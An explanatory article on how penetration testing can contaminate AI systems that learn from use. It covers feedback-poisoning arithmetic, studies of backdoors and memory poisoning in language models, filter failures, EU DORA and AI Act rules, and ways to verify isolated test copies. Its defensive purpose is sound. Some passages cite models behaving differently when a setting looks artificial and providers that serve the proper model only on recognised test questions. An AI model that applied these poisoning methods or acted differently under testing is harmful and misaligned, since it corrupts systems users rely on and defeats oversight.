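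For automatic selection among answers, the owner can calculate the effect almost exactly. Suppose a system chooses between two standard replies to a common question and sends whichever has the higher approval rate. Reply A has 60% approval over 10,000 ratings, or 6,000 thumbs-up. Reply B has 55%. Reply A loses its place when *d* false thumbs-down marks bring its rate below B's:

6,000 / (10,000 + *d*) < 0.55

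This happens at *d* = 910. But many systems count only recent ratings, so that they can respond when users' needs change. If this one looks at the latest 2,000 ratings, each false mark also pushes out an older rating, and 60% of those were thumbs-up. The condition becomes

0.60 × (2,000 − *d*) / 2,000 < 0.55

and 167 false marks are enough.

In both versions, the testers need about 8.3% of the ratings that the system counts, so the outcome here depends on their share. The length of the system's memory determines how many clicks that share requires, and 167 is fewer than the 200 test ratings in the support-bot example. A new reply is even easier to promote. If B has only 500 ratings, 63 false thumbs-up marks would lift it above A without changing A's score.

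The mistake may not correct itself either. The false marks drop out only after reply A receives another 2,000 honest ratings. If the system has stopped showing reply A, users no longer rate it, and the false marks stay indefinitely. Many selection systems avoid this by continuing to show the losing reply to a few users. The owner should find out whether theirs does.

### How long the change lasts

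A spam filter that learns from incoming mail also learns from mail that spammers write, so a spammer can craft messages to make it less accurate. Spam filters had this problem long before chatbots did. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) cites a 2008 study by Nelson and others as an early example of the threat.

In *FDI* (short for "feedback data injection"), Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for the same weakness in AI coding assistants. Because attacking a commercial product could have harmed its users, they built their own assistant around a model with 350 million weights and trained it in five rounds on public code that stood in for user feedback. Users could correct a suggestion, and the model would learn from the correction. This gave an attacker more control than a thumbs-up would, because they could type the answer they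 wanted the model to learn.

Nine poisoned samples among 85,082 in the last round were enough to plant each of three backdoors. The backdoors made the model suggest insecure code (in 69% of attempts), an advertisement (21%) or a malicious software package (29%). Nine samples were about 0.01% of the total, a smaller share than the 5,000 prompts in the Cursor-sized example. Sun and colleagues estimate that if every account gave the same amount of feedback, about ten malicious accounts could manipulate a system with 100,000 users who share their data. A large test team has about ten people, though the model in the study was tiny and commercial systems may behave differently.

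In another experiment, the researchers poisoned only the first round, then trained on clean data, and the backdoors faded. At the lowest dose, all three had stopped working by the third round. At a hundred times that dose, they still worked in 31% to 96% of attempts after four clean rounds. When the researchers repeated the lowest dose in the fifth round, two of the backdoors returned to nearly their earlier strength, and the third to about two-thirds of its earlier strength.

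Souly and colleagues also saw backdoors fade with clean training. Continued fine-tuning on harmless examples almost eliminated one backdoor in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Training directly against the bad behaviour was much quicker. For the German-answering version of GPT-3.5, 50 to 100 examples of the correct behaviour greatly weakened the backdoor but did not quite remove it.

The effect of a single small test will therefore probably wear off in a system that keeps learning from fresh, clean data. But users still get the altered answers in the meantime, and two clean rounds take two months if the model is updated monthly. Regular testing could also renew the effect before it has gone. Some operators retrain on all the data they have ever collected, so the testers' examples go back into the model each time until someone deletes them.

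Stored memories, by contrast, don't need many examples to form, and clean traffic doesn't weaken them. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid text in documents, web pages and code to make AI assistants store false memories about their users. The assistants did so in up to 99.8% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6, and the false memories could resurface in several later conversations. Those percentages cover only storage, and to do harm, a false memory must also resurface at the right moment and change what the assistant does.

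In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that one bad memory entry can influence an agent for a long time. They found that agents that write and look up memories more readily are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against hidden instructions don't cover this attack.

Some of the reported success rates probably overstate the danger in real products. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) examines an earlier attack that used only ordinary queries. The attack's inventors claimed to store a false entry in the agent's memory over 95% of the time and to change its behaviour over 70% of the time in most tests, but largely under idealised conditions. Another earlier attack needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that removing duplicates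 would stop it.

For the owner of a live system, how many people share the memory matters more than how often attacks succeed. If a whole company shares it, a single successful attempt can affect other employees, however much other traffic there is.

### Tests that aren't meant to poison anything

Most penetration tests of chatbots examine how the model behaves now and don't try to poison it. The testers look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and try to extract information that should stay private, such as customer records or the operator's hidden instructions. None of the experiments above measured how such a test affects a model that later trains on it.

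Testers can still work out which parts of the system could learn from a test. Sun and colleagues listed the components of coding assistants that companies or researchers have improved with user feedback. In the table below, the first two columns follow their list, and the third applies it to a jailbreak or extraction test.

| Component | What it can learn from | What the test would add |
|---|---|---|
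| Filter on incoming prompts | Prompts, and whether users accepted the results | Many hostile prompts, some followed by acceptance |
| Stored examples and cached answers | Prompts and users' corrected answers | Little, unless testers submit corrections |
| The model itself | Prompts and users' corrected answers | Little in such a system; more if it also trains on ratings or whole conversations |
| Filter on outgoing answers | Prompts, answers and acceptance | Harmful answers that a user seemed to welcome |
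| Ranking of possible answers | Answers and acceptance | Refusals that a user rejected, and leaks that a user accepted |

If the operator judges satisfaction from behaviour, a tester's normal working habits can produce misleading signals. A tester whose request is refused rephrases it, tries again and eventually leaves, which looks like a customer who got no help. If the bot gives away a claim history, the tester copies it and asks for more, which looks like a delighted customer. The signals are therefore consistently wrong about the answers that matter most for security.

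If the operator fine-tunes on whole conversations, a test may change the model even if the testers behave neutrally. A successful jailbreak leaves a log in which a harmful request gets a full and polite reply, and training then treats that reply as an example to copy. Successful extraction also puts customer details that had been only in a database into the conversation log, and training could carry them into the weights.

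A manual test, however, usually lacks the repetition that made the poisoning experiments work. Someone who tries forty different ideas in an afternoon gives the model forty weak, unrelated lessons, and many attempts will end in a correct refusal. Automated tools are more worrying because they may send the same attack thousands of times with small changes. The owner should ask for the testers' scripts as well as their aims, since a tool meant to find jailbreaks could supply as many consistent examples as a deliberate poisoner would.

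Some tests produce no data for the model to learn from. These include attacks on the login page or the cloud configuration, which produce no conversation, and jailbreak attempts that the software blocks before they reach any log used for training. A filter that retrains on blocked prompts would still learn from those attempts.

### How much filters and release checks help

Operators whose models learn from users normally filter the data first. These filters are good at catching some kinds of bad data, such as duplicates, broken code and absurdly long replies. But Sun and colleagues' poisoned samples were well-formed enough to pass such filters. In a second system, which looked up past corrections to use as examples, the feedback mechanism accepted 88 of 94 malicious samples.

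They then tried three methods designed to find poisoned data. The first groups samples by how the model represents them internally. On one of the backdoors, it caught 44% of the malicious samples but also discarded 45% of the clean ones, so it did no better than discarding samples at random. The second discarded only 2% of the clean samples but caught just 2% to 3% of the malicious ones, which is hardly better than chance. The third looks for words that don't fit their surroundings. It caught about half of the words planted for the backdoors, but only about one in a thousand of the words it flagged had been planted. It would also have removed 46% of feedback that contained no poison.

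Filters can work when the task is simple. Wang and colleagues used proofs and experiments to study classifiers that update after every example. A rule that only limits how extreme an example may be was weak, because an attacker could steer the classifier quickly without breaking it. Rules that compare each new example with typical ones did better if the owner had set them up on clean data. They worked best when the classes were easy to tell apart, and less well when the examples had many features and the classes lay close together. The results apply most directly to something like a spam filter or a safety classifier, since a chatbot's training data is much harder to filter.

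Ordinary test traffic may be easier to filter than these experiments suggest, because most testers aren't trying to hide from the training pipeline. A thousand requests for the administrator's password look odd in an insurer's logs. But a filter for odd prompts will miss the testers' more natural ones, which may be the ones that succeed. Sun and colleagues suggest filtering by user instead of by sample, and leaving out feedback from suspicious accounts. A real attacker can get round this by buying or borrowing normal accounts, but an authorised tester has no reason to, and the owner already knows which accounts to leave out.

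Checks before release have a different weakness in that they usually measure the wrong thing. In one version of the *LLM Hypnosis* experiment, the attackers put false claims straight into the training data. The model's general knowledge score was 63.2% before training and 62.9% after it, yet the trained model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions. Souly and colleagues' poisoned models also behaved normally until they were given the trigger phrase. OpenAI's release checks in April 2025 missed even a broad change in GPT-4o's manner, so such checks could easily miss a narrow one.

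A check has a good chance of finding a narrow change if it covers the right subject. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. After a penetration test, the owner can also read the testers' log. Before each new version goes live, the engineers can try the requests that succeeded and those that the bot correctly refused. They should pose them both as open questions, as customers would, and as a choice between a good answer and a bad one. The choice format may reveal a shift before it appears in conversation.

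## What only a test on the live system can show, and when the law requires one

A test copy keeps hostile data away from users, but an attack that fails on the copy may still work on the live system. In production, for example, the insurer's support bot has a search index that holds last week's tickets, and some of its answers come from a cache that thousands of customers have filled. A new copy has an empty cache and a few dozen invented tickets, so a tester has very little data for checking whether one customer's details can leak into another customer's answer.

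The live bot also looks up claims in a database and sends email through another company's service. In a test copy, engineers usually replace the database and email service with stand-ins that return canned replies. Testers will report a hole that doesn't exist if the stand-in accepts any request while the real database checks permissions, and they will miss a real hole if only the stand-in checks them.

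A test copy also becomes outdated as the live system changes. Developers regularly update AI applications and their standing instructions, and Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* points out that such a change alters how the model responds. If an insurer retunes its filter every week and copies the system in March, a test on that copy in May will miss every change made since.

The staff who respond to attacks are the hardest part of a live system to copy. Three hundred requests for other people's claim histories should set off an alert, but then somebody has to see it, decide that it is an attack and block the account, perhaps late on a Friday. Nobody watches a copy for attacks, so the owner has to test the live system, without warning the people who defend it, to find out how long the response takes. Models may also behave differently when a setting looks artificial.

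Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* recommends testing an application through its production user interface as much as possible, because that is closest to real use. It also advises testers who used another endpoint (an address at which software receives requests) to say so in their report and consider repeating the test on the production one.

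Microsoft doesn't recommend running every test on the live product. Its guide suggests starting with the base model and testing versions of the product with and without their safety measures. Few owners would switch off a live product's filters, so that comparison needs a separate system. The guide is mainly about harmful content, such as hate speech, and doesn't cover models that learn from use. The argument about realism applies equally to those models, but Microsoft had no reason to weigh it against the risk that testing would change the model.

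The guide also advises testers to record the date, prompt, output and any unique identifier for each example, so that others can reproduce it. On a learning system, engineers can also search the training data for these identifiers.

### Three faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives detailed evidence that the model people use can differ from the one engineers evaluated. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on all three. Between August and early September 2025, three faults made some answers worse. Anthropic attributes these faults to infrastructure alone, so a model with the same weights could answer well on one server and badly on another.

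The best-measured fault was in routing. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across the servers, increased the misrouting. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

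The same fault was much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. A tester who used Vertex AI to test a product that ran on Anthropic's own service would almost certainly have missed the fault.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers with Google chips, and the servers began to produce tokens that made no sense in context. An English question might get an answer with a Thai word in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The problem affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

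At about the same time, engineers released a change to the code that picks each token. The change exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that turns a program into instructions for a chip. The bug could exclude the most likely next token. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), and switching debugging tools on or off could make it appear or disappear. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Engineers confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Sonnet 4 but could not reproduce it there.

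The compiler bug is the best argument in the account against relying on a test copy. Test copies often run on cheaper hardware, with few users and with debugging tools on, and any of these differences could have hidden the bug.

Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks and an initial release to a small group of users. The evaluations did not detect the problems users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also noisy. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

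None of this involved an attack, and Anthropic does not report that any of the faults made Claude less safe. Nor would a live test necessarily have found them. When 0.8% of requests were going astray, the chance that 200 independent requests would include at least one of them was

1 − 0.992^200 = 80%

But Anthropic's routing was "sticky": follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. If a tester had sent all 200 messages in one conversation, most likely none would have gone to the wrong server; otherwise, nearly all would have. Many short sessions, from different accounts and on different days, would have had a much better chance of reaching the fault.

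Those sessions can use ordinary questions, which can reveal a request sent to the wrong server or a stray Thai word in an answer, with little risk to a model that learns from them. Anthropic's experience therefore strongly supports checking the live system regularly, but gives less reason to attack it.

### Attackers are there already

People who favour live testing sometimes argue that a test adds little because hostile users attack the model anyway, which is often true of a popular public chatbot. If the bot gets 1,000 jailbreak attempts a day, a tester who tries forty different ideas adds 4% to that day's total and probably nothing new. The operator's training pipeline has to handle such prompts all year, so if forty more could damage the model, the operator already has a serious problem.

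The argument is much weaker for an automated test that repeats one attack thousands of times. Other people's attacks are usually varied, so the test may supply nearly all the examples of that attack, even if it sends only a small share of the hostile prompts.

Existing attacks can make a test more dangerous. Suppose a model picks up a harmful behavior after about eighty consistent examples, and attackers have already put forty into the training data. Another forty from the testers would then be enough to establish the behavior.

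The model could also learn more from an authorised attack than from a real one, unless someone excludes the testers' accounts from training. An operator that catches a real attacker will normally block the account and may drop its conversations from the training data. But operators often exempt testers from automatic blocks so that the test can continue, and may give them accounts or information that an outsider would struggle to get.

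Finally, many systems have hardly any attackers. A bot that answers staff questions about holiday allowance may never have received a jailbreak attempt before the test, so every attempt would come from the testers.

An owner can check the argument against the logs by counting the attacks of each kind that the system received in the last update cycle and comparing those counts with what the testers plan to send. If the testers would double the number of examples of any one attack, the owner can't take reassurance from the fact that attackers already target the system.

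### When EU financial firms must test live

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 regulation on how the financial sector withstands computer failures and attacks, requires some financial firms to carry out threat-led penetration tests in production. In these tests, the testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the firm. According to *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), Springlex's unofficial copy of DORA's Article 26, a firm must hold such a test at least every three years, unless its authority asks for a different interval. Each test must cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions, and testers must perform it "on live production systems supporting such functions".

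This requirement applies only to firms that the authorities select. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the criteria. They cover, for example, the largest banks, and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An insurer normally has to exceed several size thresholds, the first of which is €1.5 billion a year in premiums. Authorities can exempt a firm that meets the criteria if its risks don't justify the test.

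The European Commission's reasons are similar to the general ones for live testing. An ordinary penetration test often examines one system in isolation and leaves out the firm's people and procedures. Defenders who know about a test are also likely to be more alert than usual, so the firm must keep it secret from them. The attack itself must last at least twelve weeks.

A small control team inside the firm manages the test. Normally, the only people in the firm who know about the test are this team and the management body. The testers report to the team at least once a week, and the team's leader can suspend the test in exceptional circumstances that put data, assets or important services at risk.

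The control team must assess the risks of testing live systems before the attack begins, and keep reviewing their possible impact throughout. The regulation requires the team to consider risks that include interruption of critical activities, corruption of data by the testers or the defenders, harm to third parties, and incomplete restoration of the affected systems.

Testers also have restoration duties. They must remove any backdoors and other malware, shut down the channels they used to control it, and tell the firm which accounts they compromised. They also need a procedure for restoring from backups later, since a backup made during the test could contain their tools. Throughout the test, the regulation forbids them any "uncontrolled modification of information and ICT assets" (ICT stands for information and communication technology).

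### A bank whose fraud model learns from confirmed cases

The delegated regulation contains nothing about AI. A bank with a learning model has to work out for itself how the rules apply.

A bank might use a model that gives every payment a fraud score, and hold payments with high scores until an analyst has checked them. The bank then labels payments "fraud" or "not fraud" based on the analysts' verdicts and later complaints from customers. It retrains the model on these labels every night, so the model is updated 84 times during a twelve-week test.

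The testers act as a criminal gang and try to move money out of accounts the bank has set up for them. When an analyst stops a payment and labels it as fraud, the label correctly describes the method, but a long run of such payments could make the model too likely to flag similar payments by honest customers.

The test payments that get through are more worrying. After a real fraud, the victim usually complains and the bank corrects the label. A test has no victim to complain, so the payment stays on record as genuine and the model learns to treat the testers' most successful method as normal behaviour. Filtering by share wouldn't help much either, because forty such payments, though a tiny share of millions, could be most of the examples the bank has of that method.

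The end of the test can make things worse, because the control team leader must then tell the defenders that it took place. Analysts may reopen the cases they labelled "fraud" and change them to "not fraud", because no crime occurred. If the software offers only those two labels, this correction teaches the model to let the same attack through next time. The bank needs a third label that removes a case from the training data.

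The testers and defenders must review the attack together within ten weeks of its end, and they may explore further scenarios on live systems. A bank that stops excluding the test accounts after week twelve could therefore train its model on traffic from these later tests.

Secrecy makes this harder, because the engineers who retrain the model would not normally know there is anything to exclude. The simplest solution is probably to put one of them on the control team. The regulation allows the team to include staff of the firm and its suppliers, but the team should be as small as possible and the supervising authority must approve its members. The bank can also tell someone outside the team if there are compelling reasons and the authority agrees.

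How far the rules require the bank to protect its model is open to interpretation. The control team must consider data corruption, and a false label in a training set is easy to describe as corrupted data. The ban on uncontrolled modification is less clear. The testers only made payments, and the bank's own pipeline changed the model, so a lawyer could argue that the testers modified nothing. The risk of incomplete restoration would be harder to dismiss, because it concerns any system affected by the test, whoever made the change. The duty to remove "backdoors and other malware" almost certainly refers to planted software, not to patterns in a model's weights.

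The rules do not exempt learning systems from live testing, but the bank has some say in planning the test. It proposes which functions to include, and its authority validates the choice. The test plan must list the methods testers may and may not use, and both the control team and the authority must approve it. A bank could propose to forbid deliberate poisoning of the live fraud model and to test that attack on a copy instead. At least one attack scenario must target data integrity, but testers could meet this requirement by trying to alter a payment record. The authority might still reject the plan if it thought the restriction made the test ineffective.

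If a fraud model learns from several banks' cases, one bank's test could also change the scores that the others get. Under Article 26, the bank and the supplier can agree that the supplier will hire the testers for a joint test with several financial firms, if the supplier's participation could reasonably be expected to harm its services to customers outside DORA's scope. This would let the supplier control what enters its training data. This arrangement doesn't permit testing a copy instead of the production system, and the financial firms remain fully responsible for the test's effects.

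### The AI Act and systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act covers models that keep learning after release, but it does not specify where to test them. The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the Act's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems, the category with the strictest obligations short of a ban. If such a system keeps learning after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop.

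For example, if a credit-scoring model wrongly turns down applicants from one district, the bank never finds out that they would have repaid. The next version trains only on people who got loans, so it lacks the data to correct the mistake.

This is narrower than the problem with penetration tests, because a tester's hostile prompt or false payment is a bad input from outside, not one of the system's own biased outputs coming back. Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to withstand unauthorised attempts to change their behaviour, with measures against data poisoning where appropriate. Contamination from a test doesn't clearly fall under that requirement either, because the tester is authorised. The same controls over what enters the training data would help with biased outputs, data poisoning and test contamination. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity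 in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal difficulties and shortcomings in these provisions even without the complication of an authorised attacker.

Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if their designs change significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether nightly retraining could ever count as a significant change of design.

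Article 15 may not apply to the bank's fraud model. According to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, the European Commission's draft guidelines do not treat a system as high-risk if its main purpose is to detect fraud. The Act's recital on credit, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, classes credit scoring as high-risk. A large bank could therefore have to include both models in a live test under DORA, while only the credit model would have to meet the AI Act's rules on feedback loops.

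Neither law discourages earlier testing. The AI Act doesn't cover testing before a system goes on the market, according to the text in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. Under Britain's guidance for government digital services, a service should have outside testing before public beta. That is easy to do once, but each update to a learning system is in effect a new release, and no bank can hold a penetration test every night. A bank can still attack a copy of its system before the twelve-week live test begins and fix what it finds, so that the testers don't spend time in production on holes that could have been found in the copy.

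## Building a test copy that matches production and is cut off from it

A bank that rehearses on a copy, or an insurer that attacks only a copy, needs the copy to behave like the live system and have no connection to it. The easiest way to get a faithful copy is to clone everything, but the clone will include the addresses to which the live system sends its logs, ratings and email. Engineers have to find and cut these connections, then show that the copy still behaves like the original.

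### Taking the snapshot

The engineers should save every part of the live system at the same moment. A filter from Monday and a search index from Thursday add up to a system that no customer ever used. For the insurer's support bot, the snapshot would include:

1. the weights of the chatbot, and of any reward model or safety classifier
2. the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that the software puts before every conversation
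3. the filters on prompts and answers, with their thresholds
4. stored memories and cached answers
5. the search index and the documents behind it
6. the tools that the bot can call, and its permissions for each
7. the sampling settings, the version of the serving software and the type of chip

People tend to forget the last item, although Anthropic's faults of 2025 came from its infrastructure and not from a change in the weights.

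The test copy needs stand-ins for the claims database and the email service. For the database, it is better to run the same software with the same permission rules and made-up customer records than to use canned replies, which can hide a real permission fault or show one that production doesn't have. For email, the engineers can set up a mail server that accepts every message but delivers none.

A company that rents its model can't copy the weights, but it can copy everything else and have the copy call the same dated model version through the same cloud service, from a separate account with training switched off. Production and the copy still share the provider, so this copy is less separate than one its owner hosts.

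### Learning switched off or on

The copy's learning loop should be off for most attacks. If it is on, a jailbreak that worked on Monday may fail on Tuesday because the model has changed, and the developers trying to fix the fault can't reproduce it. The testers should also reset the memories, caches and search index to the snapshot before each new attack, because these can change even when the weights are frozen.

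The feedback loop has to be on to test whether hostile feedback can change the system. The copy then needs ordinary users as well as testers, because honest ratings may dilute the hostile ones. A script or a second language model can simulate these users by asking everyday questions and rating some of the answers. They should rate answers about as often as real customers do. If real customers rate 2% of answers and the simulated ones rate every answer, the copy gets fifty times as much honest feedback per conversation as it should, and the attack will look harder than it is.

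The engineers should run two branches from the same checkpoint, with the same simulated customers in both and the testers in only one. The difference between the branches at the end is the effect of the attack. Comparing the attacked model with the original would also capture whatever the model learned from the simulated customers. Training is partly random, so repeating each branch a few times will show how far branches drift apart by chance.

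A copy has a big advantage over production because engineers can run its updates faster. If the live system updates monthly, they can run the copy's next three updates in a row and see in days what would otherwise take a quarter. The copy's main weakness is that its simulated customers are probably more patient and consistent than real ones. Replaying old conversations is more realistic in some ways, but the customers in them can't react to new answers, and the conversations contain a lot of personal data.

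### Removing personal data

Erika Dean, security chief of the software-testing company Tricentis, says in Help Net Security's *Production data in testing is still common* that she has seen several companies put production data into test environments because some checks, such as validating social security numbers, need very accurate data. She wants to keep production data out of test environments as far as possible, since their controls are sometimes weaker than those in production.

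Invented tickets can work better than real ones for testing leaks between customers. If every invented customer has a unique claim number, testers can trace any of these numbers that turns up in somebody else's answer. But a few dozen tidy tickets won't properly test a search index that normally holds a hundred thousand messy ones, so the engineers should generate them in bulk, with the lengths, spelling mistakes and near-duplicates of the real collection.

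Some tests only work with real records. The NCSC lists several ways to disguise them, including masking values, swapping them between records, and pseudonymisation, which removes identifying details and keeps them separately. Those details should stay out of the test environment. Free text is harder to disguise than a table because the content can identify someone even without a name, as in a ticket about a vicar whose barn burned down in March.

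If the model has trained on customers' conversations, its weights can also contain personal data, and no masking tool works on weights. The NCSC describes a model as a representation of its training data, from which an attacker may be able to extract information. The copied weights therefore need the same access controls as the live ones, and the owner should securely delete the copy after the test and any retests.

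### What the copy costs to run

Suppose the support bot's model has 70 billion weights, each taking two bytes. The weights alone fill

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB

of memory. With chips that hold 80 GB each, the copy needs two for the weights and perhaps four in all, to leave room for conversations. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, four chips cost about $4,000 for two weeks of continuous running, or $1,200 if the engineers switch them on for only 100 working hours. A test with the loop on costs more. Two branches with three repeats each need six training runs for every simulated update, and the engineers will know what one costs.

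A smaller or compressed model costs less to run and is good enough for rehearsing the test or attacking the login page, but it may answer hostile prompts differently from the live model. The owner should repeat any important result on the full model.

### What a checksum proves

A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file. With a modern method such as SHA-256, two files with the same checksum can be treated as identical down to the last bit. If the test copy's weight file has the same checksum as the production file, the copy has the right weights.

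This doesn't verify the prompt, the filters or the search index. The engineers should calculate checksums for those files too, because it takes minutes and catches the most common mistake, using an old version of a file. But a checksum can't show that two servers will do the same thing with the same files, because that depends on the serving software, the chips and the settings at the moment of each request.

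Comparing one answer from each system also can't show whether the two match, because even a single system's answers vary. Some of this variation is deliberate, since the software picks each token at random, in proportion to probabilities that the model supplies. The rest is unintended. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the other requests that a chip is handling at the same time and to differences between the machines that successive requests reach. They sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly for two weeks, and the probabilities for the first token of the reply kept fluctuating around their averages.

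The owner therefore has to compare many answers from the copy with many from production and ask whether both sets could have come from the same system.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way of doing this that needs only the text of the answers. In their main experiments it went as follows:

1. Choose 25 prompts. Theirs asked the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia.
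2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from each system, with the same settings and a limit of 50 tokens. This gives about 250 answers from each.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Average these counts for pairs within system A, for pairs within system B, and for pairs with one answer from each.
5. Calculate the distance between the systems.
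6. Work out how often a distance that large would arise by chance.

The distance is

(average within A) + (average within B) − 2 × (average between A and B)

Suppose two answers from the copy match in 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from production. If a copy answer and a production answer also match in 12, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match in only 9, it is 6. (The published version rescales the counts, which changes the units but not the idea.)

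For the last step, a program can pool all 500 answers, split them at random into two groups, keeping each answer with its prompt, and recalculate the distance. It does this, say, 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the difference is significant at the 5% level, and the owner concludes that the copy doesn't match production.

The power of such a test is the chance that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues tried theirs on compressed models and on models that added a hidden watermark to their text. With ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4%, so the test would miss a typical difference of this kind about one time in four. It was much worse at distinguishing a model at full numerical precision from the same model at 16 bits. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples,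 even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages. An owner can reasonably hope that the test will detect a copy that is several updates behind.

Gao and colleagues also compared 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with the weights that Meta had published. They flagged 11, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, although the name on the service was the right one. (Liang co-founded Together AI, a provider whose services all passed. The paper discloses this.)

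Coding tasks and general instructions exposed more mismatches than the Wikipedia passages, so the owner should choose prompts that resemble the system's real work. For a penetration test, some should be harmless questions that almost trigger a refusal, such as how to see a spouse's claim. The prompts should go through the whole application in both production and the test copy, so the comparison covers the system prompt and the filters as well as the model. Half of the requests go to production, and the owner should keep that half out of training, like any other test traffic.

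Passing the comparison test is weak evidence that the copy matches production if a bad copy would pass too. The owner can check this by altering the copy on purpose, for instance by giving it last month's system prompt, and confirming that the test detects the change. The owner can also compare production with itself, which at the 5% significance level should raise a false alarm only about one time in twenty. Running the test on several sets of prompts makes a false alarm more likely. With three independent sets, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Gao and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the significance level by the number of sets.

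### Cheaper and more sensitive comparisons

Some systems also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each candidate token. These carry much more information than the chosen token. The test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends one letter, asks for one token back, and averages each candidate's log probability over several requests. It then compares the averages from two systems, using the same kind of random dealing to judge the difference.

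Chauvin and colleagues compared log probabilities with Model Equality Testing on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Many of the changes were tiny, down to one step of fine-tuning. They scored each method by how often it gave an altered model a larger difference than an unaltered one, where guessing would score 0.5. Log probabilities scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents with log probabilities and $146 with Model Equality Testing. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. But an owner who hosts the model can usually read them in both production and the test copy, and should probably start with this test.

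When a service returns only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* offers another cheap method. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in that paper, look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied for first place in the answer. Suppose the leading token's score is ahead by *d*. Considering only those two, the software picks the leader with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

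where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. A lead of 0.01 hardly matters at a temperature of 1, where the leader wins 50.25% of the time. At a temperature of 0.01 it wins 73% of the time. A minute change in the model can therefore turn an even split into a lopsided one. On an ordinary prompt at that temperature, one token wins every time before the change and after it, and nobody can see a difference.

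To find border inputs, the researchers sent short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and kept those that got more than one answer. For most commercial services, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They tried the method on 131 services and reported that it cost one-thirtieth as much as other methods that use only text.

A method this sensitive may flag a copy because it runs on slightly different chips, even though no attack would turn out differently on it. An owner with several kinds of server in production should accept a copy that matches any of them. Gao and colleagues did something similar by flagging a service only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version of Meta's model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to allow for such legitimate variation. The test stayed within its false-alarm limit for all 26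 ordinary honest services they tried, and a few hundred requests were enough to detect when a different model answered 10% of them. That would be useful to an owner whose live system sends some customers to a trial version, since a copy of the main version matches only what the other customers get.

Other work assumes that the provider is cheating. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines providers that recognise test questions and use the proper model only for those, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) counters this with test prompts that look like ordinary traffic. An owner checking its own copy doesn't need such precautions, but a customer might if it has reason to doubt that a vendor's "staging version" is the one on sale.

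None of these tests shows which part of the copy is wrong or whether the difference matters for security. When one fails, the engineers have to swap the parts of the snapshot one at a time to find the cause.

### How quickly the results go out of date

If a model is updated every five hours, as Cursor described, a copy is out of date the same day, and production is updated about 67 times during a two-week test. Rented models can be far more stable. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months and found, for example, 2.2 apparent changes per service per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. A copy that uses such a service might match production for months, provided that the company's own prompts and filters stay the same.

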